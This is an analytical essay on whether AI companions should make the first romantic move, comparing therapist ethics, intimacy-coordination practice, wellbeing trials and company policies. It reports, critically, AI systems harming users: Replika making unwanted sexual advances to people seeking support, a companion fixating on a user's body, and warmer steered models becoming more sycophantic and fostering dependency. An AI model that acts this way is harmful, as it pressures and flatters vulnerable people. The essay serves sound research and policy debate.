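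Pope and Vetter argue that a ban would be reasonable even if the rate were much lower. Most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone, but drunk driving is still illegal because the injuries are severe and nobody can tell in advance which journeys will cause them. The argument is sound if people lose little under the ban, which is true in therapy because a client can look for a partner almost anywhere else.

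### Crossings, violations and the slippery slope

Therapists also have to decide about smaller things, such as hugs, gifts and first names. In *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), Gutheil and Gabbard proposed "boundary crossing" as a neutral term for any departure from a therapist's usual role, and "boundary violation" for a crossing that harms the client. In *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* (1998), they narrowed "crossing" to harmless or helpful departures and used "violation" for harmful or exploitative ones.

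Their examples of boundary crossings include a therapist who sent flowers to a patient who had given birth after years of apparent infertility, and another who accepted an embrace from a patient who had just learned that her son was dead. Refusing the embrace would probably have devastated the patient. Their examples of boundary violations include a therapist who ends every session with a hug and "I love you".

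The same act can be either, depending on the circumstances. An analyst from Vienna, where helping a woman with her coat was ordinary politeness, moved to the American Midwest and began treating a young woman. By the first cold day of winter, she had developed erotic feelings for him she had not dared to mention. When he stepped forward to take her coat, she felt as if he were about to undress her. He noticed her awkwardness, asked about it and did not repeat the gesture.

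Gutheil and Gabbard think it matters a lot whether the therapist and patient can talk about what happened. In another of their cases, a therapist blurted out at the end of a session that she was going to visit her sick mother. The slip ended up helping the therapy, because she raised it herself when she returned and the patient realised that his own mother had always burdened him with her problems in the same way.

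Because the distinction depends on the result, it is more useful for judging a case afterwards than for deciding what to do next. It is even less useful to a companion model. The analyst could see that his patient was uncomfortable, but a text companion receives only what the user types, and a user who closes the app gives no reason for leaving. A model can raise an awkward moment later, as the therapist did, only if the app has kept a record of it.

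Small crossings worry therapists mainly because they can lead to larger ones. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a typical sequence that starts with first names and personal conversation. The therapist then pats the patient on the shoulder and later hugs them. Meetings outside the office follow, then sessions over lunch, then dinner, and eventually sex. Gutheil and Gabbard consider a sudden jump from talking to intercourse quite rare, but they insist that many crossings, and even violations, never lead to sex.

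Both statements can be true, because most misconduct may begin with small boundary crossings even if few such crossings lead to it. Pooled national surveys suggest that about 4.4% of American therapists, or 44 in every 1,000, have had sex with a client. Suppose that all 44 had lunch with the client first, and that 400 of the other 956 also had lunch with a client. Only about one in ten of the therapists who had lunch with a client would then have had sex with one. The lunch figures are invented, because the surveys of offenders and victims do not count lunches that were not followed by sex.

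Gutheil and Gabbard believe that licensing boards have ignored this distinction. In one case they criticise, a patient asked a doctor for the names of local churches, and the doctor included his own. An expert witness testified that the two might end up sitting together, which could lead to all kinds of violations. Another patient reported her internist for phoning one evening to check on her after she had wept in his office over several deaths in her family. Kroll (2001) goes further and argues that the whole concept of boundaries has expanded unnecessarily and unhelpfully.

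Whether or not therapists face a slippery slope, language models do in long conversations, so developers have good reason to watch for small steps. The critics' warning still applies, because most warm remarks are just friendly. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a cartoon in which a patient holds out his hand and his therapist sneers, "Nice try!" A companion that treated every friendly message as the start of a seduction would be similarly unpleasant to talk to.

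### Comparing the two cases

The therapists' ban rests on several premises, and some of them fit companion models much better than others.

| Premise behind the ban | Whether it holds for a companion model |
|---|---|
| The client confides and the therapist reveals little | Mostly. A model may offer confidences, but they are invented |
| Clients are often vulnerable | Often, though opening an app is weaker evidence of distress than seeking therapy |
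| The client has no duty to keep the boundary | Yes |
| The therapist has promised to act in the client's interest | Only if the operator sells the product as support |
| The client did not come for romance | True of some products and false of others |
| Sexual contact often does serious harm | Unknown |

Therapists' rule about responsibility carries over best to companions. *This Couldn't Happen to Me*, an article on misconduct in psychotherapy, places all responsibility on the clinician because patients have no professional code to follow. A companion's user hasn't agreed to a code of conduct either. But a model has no licence to lose and no colleague to consult, so in practice the duty has to fall on the operator and, for some personas, on their author.

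Power is harder to compare. A therapist's power comes from professional standing and from knowing the client's secrets. An operator also has the user's secrets, in a complete written record, and can change or delete the user's partner overnight. But an operator is after revenue, while a therapist who seduces a client is after sex. Gutheil and Gabbard regard the fee as a boundary because it reminds both people that therapy is work and not love. On an app with a paid romantic mode, the fee has the opposite meaning because the customer is paying for love.

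Many users of companion chatbots are lonely or distressed. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), a commentary co-written by the psychiatrist Allen Frances, says loneliness drives these products' popularity and warns that their apparent privacy and endless approval make people confide faster. This supports caution about companions making advances, but it doesn't justify treating every user as a patient, since someone who spends an evening flirting with a fictional character may be perfectly happy.

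The comparison with therapists depends most on what the operator has promised. Someone who installs an app to have a virtual boyfriend hasn't been offered treatment, so a romantic message from the boyfriend breaks no promise. The Replika users who wanted emotional support and got sexual advances had a much stronger complaint, close to a therapy client's. The APA's draft code could help to separate such cases, because it defines psychological health services to include any approach "intended to improve" a client's mental health. An operator that advertises its companion as a help with anxiety or grief comes close to that definition, whatever its terms of service say.

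General assistants fall between these two kinds of product. The developer usually promises neither therapy nor romance, but a woman who uses one to get through a divorce still relies on it for support. A therapist's caution about advances makes sense in that case, because she has shown that she wants support, not romance.

The harm figures for therapy do not apply to companion models. A client whose therapist seduces them loses the treatment, and often has to keep the affair secret to protect the therapist's career. A companion's user may suffer in other ways, or not at all, and a percentage from a 1991 survey of psychologists can't show which.

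### When the client makes the advance

The main difficulty with the analogy is that therapists must refuse intimacy even when the client initiates it. *This Couldn't Happen to Me* says the clinician must decline any boundary violation that a patient "requests, demands, provokes, or initiates" and then explore what lies behind it. Psychiatric Times' *Boundary Concerns in Clinical Practice* accepts that patients may initiate violations but still holds the clinician responsible for preventing them. The sex researchers William Masters and Virginia Johnson wrote that a therapist who seduced a patient should be charged with rape, regardless of which of them initiated it.

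The analogy with therapists supports the no-romance rule if it is applied in full. Therapists may neither make romantic advances to clients nor accept them, so a companion that answered "I love you" with "I love you too" would break their rule, just as one that said it first would. Anyone who argues that models should wait for the user because therapists may not make advances uses only half of that rule, and needs a reason for leaving out the rest.

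The therapists' ban on romance with clients rests partly on doubt about the client's consent, since the wish for a relationship may come from dependence or transference. That doubt counts against a romance no matter who starts it. The ban also rests on the pressure an advance creates, because a client may go along with it for fear of losing the therapist's help. This second reason applies only when the therapist makes the move. A defender of user-led romance can reasonably accept the argument about pressure and reply that the doubt about consent is weaker with AI companions.

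The reply is convincing for some users, such as a man who downloads a romance app and chooses a boyfriend on the first evening. He has not confided anything yet and does not depend on any companion there. It is less convincing for a woman who has talked to a general assistant about her depression every night for six months and then writes that she loves it. Her message is a user-led escalation, so the matching rule would let the model respond in kind. But her wish may come from the same dependence that makes a client's wish suspect. The therapists' reasoning therefore applies much more strongly to her than to him, although both users went first.

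A defender could answer that people often fall in love with a friend who has supported them through a bad year, and nobody thinks the friend must refuse. Like the friend, a general assistant has made no professional promise. That is a fair point, although a friend is also free to leave and has something to lose, which limits how one-sided the friendship can become. The defender can also argue that the therapists' rule removes only one person from a client's possible partners, while a no-romance rule for every companion model would deny a whole kind of relationship to adults who have asked for it. Pope and Vetter's comparison with drunk driving is therefore much less persuasive here.

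Even without a ban on romance, much of the therapists' practice is worth keeping. The operator would be responsible for misreadings, including when a model mistakes thanks for flirtation. The model would never treat a user's confession of loneliness as a cue for an advance. An operator that offered both support and romance could keep them apart and require a pause before a user switches between them. A one-day pause would at least stop a user from switching in the middle of a crisis, though two years would be absurd for an app. Standard 10.07, which bans treating a former lover, is harder to borrow. It would stop a romantic companion from giving its user any kind of therapy, although many people who became depressed would turn to a partner first.

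Therapists also have practice saying no kindly. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a patient who threw herself at her therapist's feet and seized his hand. He gently told her that this was interesting but wasn't therapy, and asked her to return to her chair, where they talked about it. They also cite a distinction between demands for love that a therapist cannot ethically meet and needs, such as the need for understanding, that a therapist should meet at least in part. A companion that declines romance can still be warm, and it has no reason to make the user feel ashamed of asking.

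### Agreement in advance among actors and role-players

Actors often perform intimate scenes with people they barely know. Film and theatre protect them in a different way, using intimacy coordinators, specialists who plan scenes of nudity or simulated sex with the director and performers. Before filming, each performer agrees in writing to exactly what they will do and show. The coordinator then choreographs the scene, much as a stunt coordinator choreographs a fight, and checks during filming that everyone keeps to the agreement. The practice spread after HBO began using coordinators in 2018, and the American actors' union published standards for it in 2020.

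Unequal power led the film industry to adopt its procedure for love scenes, as it led therapists to adopt their boundary rules. A young actor who objects to a director's sudden idea may fear losing the part. The industry chose a procedure instead of a ban because the love scene was part of the job the actor had accepted. Both performers have already agreed to the kiss, so the concern is whether anything happens that they did not agree to, not which character kisses the other first.

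Tabletop role-playing games are closer to a conversation with a companion, because the players have no script. Many groups set limits before they start. A "line" is material that must never come up, and a "veil" is material that can be part of the story but must stay out of view. Some groups also put a card marked with an X on the table, which any player can touch to remove whatever has just happened, without having to explain why.

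People who engage in sexual role-play often agree on a safeword, because a character's "no" may be part of the story and they need another word that always means the person wants to stop. A companion model may likewise continue a love scene past a refusal, but users shouldn't need a special word to turn down an advance. A plain "stop" should end the scene unless the user has deliberately arranged otherwise.

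A stop signal for a companion would work best as a control in the app, since objections typed into the chat often fail. Pressing it could end the scene, remove the romantic instructions from the text the model receives, and save the new limit so that later conversations include it. The X-card's rule against asking for reasons is also worth copying. A companion that responded with hurt feelings would discourage users from pressing the control.

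This approach can permit a model to initiate intimacy within limits the user has set, so it supports the prior-permission rule. It also treats adults as capable of knowing what they want, which the therapists' rule does only in part. But the evidence that it prevents harm is limited. It consists largely of accounts from people who work or play this way, with nothing comparable to the decades of research on therapists.

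The comparison with acting is also imperfect. Actors leave their roles when a scene ends, but a companion's user may stay in role for years, and the user's feelings are usually real. Part of an intimacy coordinator's job is to stand up to the director, whereas the operator of a companion app writes the consent form, runs the scene and earns more if it continues. Permission can also become outdated. Someone who invited a companion to flirt when life was going well may be grieving months later and have forgotten that the setting exists. Film sets deal with this by letting performers withdraw consent before a scene is shot, and role-players stop to ask whether everyone is all right. An app could ask for permission again every few months, in plain language and outside the story, and treat no reply as refusal.

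The therapists' rule and the actors' procedure conflict less than they seem to, because a client has come for help and an actor has agreed to play a love scene. The man at Mara's bakery counter is hard to classify. Picking a character is a little like accepting a part, but he hadn't agreed to a love scene, and what he asked for after his terrible day was closer to what a client wants. The actors' procedure would fit him better if he had chosen Mara because he read that she was secretly in love with him, but it might stop fitting on an evening when he wanted to talk about his divorce.

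## What is known about effects on wellbeing

Finding out whether a companion model's advances leave people better or worse off takes studies of people who talk to models, not evidence from therapy or film sets. An unwanted advance is harmful in itself, as many Replika reviewers made clear, but even a welcome one might help or hurt someone over the following months. The closest experiments varied how strongly a model tried to bond with people, but not whether it flirted.

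### Turning a model's warmth up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two large UK trials that studied relationship-seeking by AI. Relationship-seeking, which need not be romantic, combines human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, with efforts to build a bond, such as disclosing more over time.

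The researchers used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the model's replies were. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers had language models write thousands of examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted the vector, another list of numbers, until adding it to the activations at one layer made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. In symbols, the activations h become h + λv, where v is the vector and λ is the dose.

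The trials used five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model behaves as usual at λ = 0. In an invented example, if a user mentions a sleepless night, the coldest version might list ways to sleep better, while the warmest might say it had been worrying about them.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but participants could have undone them by asking for a different style. The researchers simulated users who, for instance, asked the model to talk like a close friend. Models following written instructions shifted by around four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model, at doses somewhat beyond those in the trials, shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

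The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5. The warmer versions in the trials were therefore probably more flattering too, and the results don't separate the effects of friendliness from those of agreement.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 adults, matched as a group to the UK population on age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one of the five versions. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional and personal matters or debated UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. People talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. In the second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month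 later.

### What happened over four weeks

The main comparison is between the two warmer versions and the two colder ones. Most outcomes below are on scales from 0 to 100, but the two health outcomes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another.

| Outcome in the four-week trial | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher |
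| How likeable it was | 5.4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 points higher |
| Emotional health (mood, anxiety, general wellbeing) | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
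| Social health (loneliness, social ties) | No clear difference (0.04 standard deviations) |

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder versions more. Over the month, people felt increasingly sad at the end of the week's conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. The feeling of being understood, which might have justified people's growing attachment, declined.

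Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment by seeing whether people would spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye or finish at once. Participants earned the same fixed sum either way, and 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after one session, although participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness, but those who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness at parting than those who did not.

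Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than in the warmest version, which people found somewhat off-putting. A developer who built the warmest possible model would probably lose users to a competitor with a more restrained model.

One of the firmer results is that health did not improve. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a meaningful benefit or harm is unlikely. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warmer version, by about 2.5 points, but this effect shrank over the month. However, these are averages over a general population, and they could hide a real benefit to a few very lonely people or real harm to a few vulnerable ones.

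Conversation topic mattered slightly more to people's emotional health than the model's warmth. Those who spent the month discussing personal matters ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations replaced something more useful rather than doing harm. That comparison was between two trials and was not randomised, so their explanation is a reasonable guess at best.

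### The people who wanted it more and liked it less

Research on addiction distinguishes between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may still want to play long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether they liked the model more or less over the month, and whether they became more or less sad when the conversations ended. Both liking and sadness increased for 45.2% of people, and both decreased for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the model more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23.0% became sadder to leave while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming.

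The researchers express the effect of warmth on this last group as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must use the warmer versions instead of the colder ones for one extra person to show the pattern. It was 23, or about 43 extra cases per 1,000 people, and the published odds ratio implies a rise from about 21% to 25%. When the researchers compared people who had emotional conversations with a warmer version and people who debated policy with a colder one, the number needed to harm was 11. That is about 91 extra cases per 1,000, or a rise from roughly 18% to 27%. The second comparison is closer to real companionship, which usually combines a warm manner with personal subjects.

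The pattern is not a diagnosis, because it depends on the direction of two trends, and a slight change in each can be enough to put someone in the group. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the model. A viewer who enjoyed a television series a little less each week but was sorry when it finished would also fit the description. The extra cases are also relative to a deliberately cold model, not to an ordinary one or to no model at all. Even so, the study assigned the versions at random, so the difference is much better evidence of cause and effect than any survey of existing users.

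### Ratings from a first conversation

To see where ordinary models fall on this scale, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model was about as warm as the steered model at λ = 0.28. The next dose up, λ = 0.5, had the strongest effects on attachment of the five tested in the trial. The trend is based on single replies scored by one automatic grader, and it doesn't cover the current generation of models. It also doesn't show whether models became more likely to flirt first.

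The researchers suggest that training is part of the reason. Training on immediate approval favours warm models, because their advantage is largest in the first conversation. A developer who tested two versions only in a first conversation would see the warmer one lead by 11 points and choose it, although the lead would be only 4 points by the twentieth session.

This is a good argument that short tests exaggerate how much people will like a warm model later. It is a weaker argument that longer tests would change the developer's choice, because users still rated the warmer versions higher at the end of the month. If both trends had stayed linear, the colder versions would have caught up in about the seventh week, but nobody has run a trial that long. A developer who wanted to avoid attachment that brings no benefit would have to measure attachment and health directly, since users may keep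 rating the warmer model higher even after long use.

An unprompted declaration of love could follow the same course, exciting at first and tiresome by the second month. Its effect could also be quite different, because a declaration is a single event that changes the relationship, while warmth continues from message to message.

### Relief from loneliness, and compared with what

Other experiments have found a benefit that the UK trials did not. The best known are in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a paper led by De Freitas that also analyzed app reviews. People felt less lonely after talking to a companion, and according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review this was true of those who had been lonelier beforehand. In a later overview, De Freitas reports that the companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task assistant, and about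 as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, the companion relieved loneliness each time but did not leave people much less lonely in general.

Over a longer period, talking to another person seems to reduce loneliness more than talking to a chatbot. Li, Folk and colleagues followed 296 students in their first term at university, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For two weeks, each student talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to another student or wrote a short journal entry. Loneliness fell more among those who texted another student than among those who used the chatbot. De Freitas points out that the students with a human partner had met them briefly face to face, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both are fair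 objections to the experiment as a test of chatbots at their best, although the chance to meet is also one of the things another student can offer and a chatbot can't.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing non-social word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. Halfway through, the Replika users felt more need for company and support than the word-game players did, but that difference had gone by the last day.

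The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, which would still matter to the people concerned. It therefore rules out much less than the UK trials do.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw more of a mind in Replika reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones. They think this may help explain how companions influence people. But those same people scored no differently on a separate questionnaire about social health. Word-game players who saw more of a mind in the games also reported larger social effects, although the link was weaker. Some people may give high answers to both kinds of question, whether they spent the three weeks using Replika or playing word games.

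The most favourable long study involved people in much greater need. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes Chinese students with severe loneliness who used Replika. After one, three and five months, their loneliness had fallen further than that of students who relied on standard psychological support. The Replika users also became less anxious around other people. Severely lonely people often improve somewhat without help, but that would apply to both groups.

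| What researchers compared the chatbot with | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Videos, a journal or a task-based assistant | One session | Chatbot better |
| A human stranger | One session | About equal |
| Another student, by text | Two weeks | Chatbot worse |
| Word games | Three weeks | No significant difference |
| A colder version of the same model | Four weeks | No clear difference in social health, which includes loneliness |
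| Standard support, for severely lonely students | Five months | Chatbot better |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The single-session experiments measured how lonely people felt at the time, while the longer trials mostly measured how lonely they were in general, and a pleasant conversation can change the first without changing the second. The UK participants were a cross-section of adults, many of whom weren't very lonely to begin with and so had little room to improve. They also all talked to a model, so if every version had helped equally, the comparison between warm and cold versions would have shown no difference.

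The length of use also matters, because people's view of a chatbot changes as they use it. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, 110 people who already had a companion began using a new, generic chatbot, and by the third week they saw it in much the same way as their own. A one-session experiment therefore measures the effect of an unfamiliar chatbot, even if it uses the same software as a long-term companion. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review of the literature, describes the evidence for relief from loneliness as emerging, and harms such as dependence as documented for some groups of users but not yet measured for whole populations.

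### Heavy use and unhappiness

Several studies have found that people who use chatbots most are worse off. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of subject. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever group they were in.

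That trial can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. A man whose wife has just left might talk to a chatbot for two hours a night because he is lonely, and the chatbot might be making him lonelier, less lonely or neither. In all three cases, he would appear in the data as a heavy user with a bad outcome. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, as De Freitas notes, so it can't show whether the average participant would have been better off without one.

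Following people for longer gives slightly better evidence of effects on wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and had come to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. People who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had felt at the start.

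Heavier use may lower wellbeing very slightly by reducing time with people. People whose intensity of use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 standard deviations less wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so they cannot establish which came first. Heavy use at the start of the year did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the end. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey. If people who were thriving or in serious trouble were more likely to drop out, the result could be wrong in either direction.

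The study also included too few people with romantic chatbot relationships to estimate the effect of romance. Among the 331 people who completed the second survey and still used chatbots, 3.3% (about 11 people) had described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner at the start, and 3.6% (about 12) did so a year later. Most users in this sample thought of a chatbot as a supportive companion or a tool, even though the app was full of characters written to flirt.

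A companion may satisfy people without making them less lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more people felt it gave them care and belonging, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness. This fits the experiments, in which people benefited during a conversation. However, a single survey can't show what would have happened to the same people without their companions.

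### What is known about romance itself

Two kinds of study have looked at romantic companions directly, and neither can show cause and effect. The first is the survey. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* covered 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30. According to Chen and Hiniker's summary, 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, and another 20–30% had at least tried one. These figures are high compared with the UK trial, where only 8% of participants, who were of all ages, used AI weekly for any kind of companionship or emotional support before the trial began. Differences in age, nationality and question wording may explain some of the gap.

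The Institute for Family Studies, whose mission is to strengthen marriage, published the survey, and the introduction is headed "AI Companions and Counterfeit Love". This is a reason to be careful with the report's interpretation of the numbers, though not to discard them. If people with a romantic chatbot have unhappier marriages, the chatbot may be the cause, or they may have turned to it because the marriage was already going badly.

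The second kind is the long interview. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on the same 16 young adults as their paper on how companions escalate. Most thought the relationship had been good for them. They said they felt understood, had gained confidence, and had learned to talk about their feelings. One man used his companions to calm down between appointments with his therapist. Another stopped both his medication and his therapy and reported less anxiety. Stopping treatment may have gone well for him, but it would be dangerous for many people to copy.

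The same interviews also describe serious harms. Seven of the 16 interviewees had broken up with their companion, and five of those had gone back. One of the five compared the relationship to taking drugs. Some interviewees neglected their studies or lost interest in human partners, including one woman who called her boyfriend the biggest victim. Four thought their companion might join them in the physical world or after death.

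Chen and Hiniker also asked how the romances began, so a few accounts cover both who made the first move and what came later. The woman whose companion had thanked her as his "human partner" said she felt much steadier with him and took her medication more reliably. She was also hurt when new safety restrictions made him refuse intimate conversation, because he had promised to love her forever. The woman whose companion kept commenting on her body went from talking to him two hours a day to talking to him from morning until she fell asleep, and she skipped classes to do so. She also said he had eased her worries and taught her what sort of man to avoid. A third woman declared her love first. Her companion turned her down for three or four days, telling her to love someone in the real world, which she found painful. He then gave in, and she now says he makes her braver.

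Good and bad effects appear in all three stories, whoever initiated intimacy. These effects are not evidence for or against letting a model go first, because each woman was describing a whole relationship and could not know how it would have gone if it had begun differently. All 16 women were also judging the effects on themselves.

There is better evidence that losing a romance hurts. De Freitas describes an analysis of what Replika users wrote on Reddit before and after the company removed erotic role-play in 2023. Sadness and signs of poor mental health increased after the removal, by more than they did after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. An operator that lets a model begin a romance therefore risks having to end it later, and reversing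 the decision would not undo its effects on the user.

### The trial nobody has run

No published trial appears to have randomised whether the person or the model initiates romance. The closest experiments varied other things. One, described in PsyPost's *Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings*, varied how attractive and how interactive a virtual character was. Students felt most drawn to a character that was both, and better conversation made no difference when the character was unattractive. Shih (2026) studied how people handle conflict with an AI partner in *From Human Love to Artificial Intimacy*. Petrova (2026) reports in *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* that men who completed a guided dating simulation over three months became less lonely and less distressed. They had signed up to practise romance, so this is weak evidence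 about people who had not.

A proper trial would recruit adults who were about to start using a companion and were open to romance, and would exclude anyone in a crisis. Everyone would get the same model, persona, memory and general warmth. Participants would be randomly assigned to one of three groups. In the first, the model could be as intimate as the user had already been, but no more. In the second, it could also initiate greater intimacy, one level at a time and at most once a week, and would have to drop the subject if the user declined or ignored it. In the third, it would stay friendly but decline romance. A separate program could check each reply against the level of intimacy the user had reached before sending it, since a model would not reliably follow these rules by itself.

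The researchers would have to compare everyone in each group, including people who never had a romance. If they compared only people who did, the first group would include only those keen enough to start one, while the second would also include some who had merely gone along with the model's advances. The second group's romances might then look worse even if those advances had harmed nobody.

Researchers would record how each person responded to the first advance, and later ask about loneliness, time with other people, pressure, and distress when the conversations stopped. They should also ask people after a month and again after a year whether they were glad the advance had happened. These follow-ups should include people who had left the app, since an operator's own ratings would miss them.

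Such a trial would need nearly 1,500 people in each group at the end to have a good chance of detecting a difference like the one in the UK trial, where 21% of people in one group and 25% in another wanted the model more and liked it less. If only 37% stayed for a year, as in the Character.AI study, each group would need about 4,000 people at the start.

Consent is the harder problem, because researchers could not ethically expose people to sexual or romantic advances without warning them beforehand that the model might make the first move. People who agree after that warning have given a kind of prior permission. Researchers could therefore use the trial to compare a model that matches the user with one that takes the initiative by agreement, but they would learn much less about a model that flirts with people who never expected it.

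A cheaper first step would be to score the Replika conversations that Guingrich and Graziano collected from participants who agreed to share them. These participants had been randomly assigned to the app and had no script, so their chats would show how often Replika initiated intimacy and how users responded. Operators could go further by switching off unprompted advances for a random half of their existing adult users. Romance would remain available to anyone who asked for it, so nobody would lose a partner. A year later, operators would know whether the users whose companions waited for them to initiate were any happier.

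## What companies and governments now allow

Most operators already have rules about intimacy, and governments have begun to write them too. A rule can limit what a model may say (a ban on explicit text), who may hear it (an age limit), or who may initiate intimacy. Only the last kind distinguishes a companion that declares its love unprompted from one that answers a user's declaration. Nearly all current rules limit content or audience. The clearest limit on initiation is a sentence in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

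### OpenAI's rule on flirting first

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) forbids the assistant to escalate emotional closeness by "initiating undue emotional familiarity or proactive flirtation". In one example, a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight. It is acceptable for the assistant to sympathise and ask what would help, but not to say that it wishes it could be there to hold the user and that talking to them makes it happy.

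Mara did much the same when she took the hand of a man at her counter who had mentioned a terrible day. OpenAI's rule also covers affection that stops short of flirting, such as telling a lonely person how special they are.

The rule stops the model from initiating intimacy but not from reciprocating, so for adults it is close to the matching rule, under which a model may go as far as the user has gone. It is less exact because the word "undue" leaves the model to judge how much familiarity is too much, and because it doesn't specify whether one flirtatious message from a user allows the model to flirt for the rest of the evening.

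The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. A user can change a "user" rule by asking, but nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule. OpenAI's notes on the October edition describe its new section on real-world ties, which covers emotional closeness, as root-level. A company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models therefore can't simply instruct them to ignore that section.

The rule is less clear about an adult who asks the model to make the first move. Flirtation that the user has requested in advance is arguably not proactive, in which case the rule would allow it. On a stricter reading, the model may not make the first move even when asked. OpenAI could clarify this by adding another example.

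A separate rule bars the assistant from writing erotica, except in contexts such as science, history or art where sensitive material is appropriate. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, the approved answer is a story without explicit details. The rule has "system" authority, so OpenAI can vary it by product or by the user's age, but users and outside developers can't.

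OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Its published safety scores don't show how often the models flirt first, so outsiders can't easily tell how well the rule works.

### The postponed adult mode

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would be able to produce erotica for adults. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reported that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, expected an "adult mode" in early 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that, after repeated delays, the project had no launch date as of September 2026 and the existing restrictions still applied.

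OpenAI's planned adult mode would change what ChatGPT may say and to whom, but OpenAI could let adults ask for explicit scenes and still forbid the model to propose them. Public argument about the plan has mostly concerned erotica and age checks, although unprompted flirting by the model could also affect users who never wanted erotica.

### Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Character.AI

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its general models, relies more on judgement than on fixed limits. Businesses that build on Claude can turn on a relationship persona, for instance in a companionship app, but Claude must still admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asks. Anthropic does not want Claude to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's interest, though it considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It also wants Claude to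 help people who rely on it for emotional support find other support.

This standard is hard to apply to a first move. The woman whose companion thanked her as "my human partner" was still glad of it more than a year later, so her case might meet the standard. But the model could not have predicted that when it wrote the essay. The constitution sets no separate limit on who may flirt first. Anthropic's usage policy bars erotic chats altogether, which leaves affection and romance to the model's judgement.

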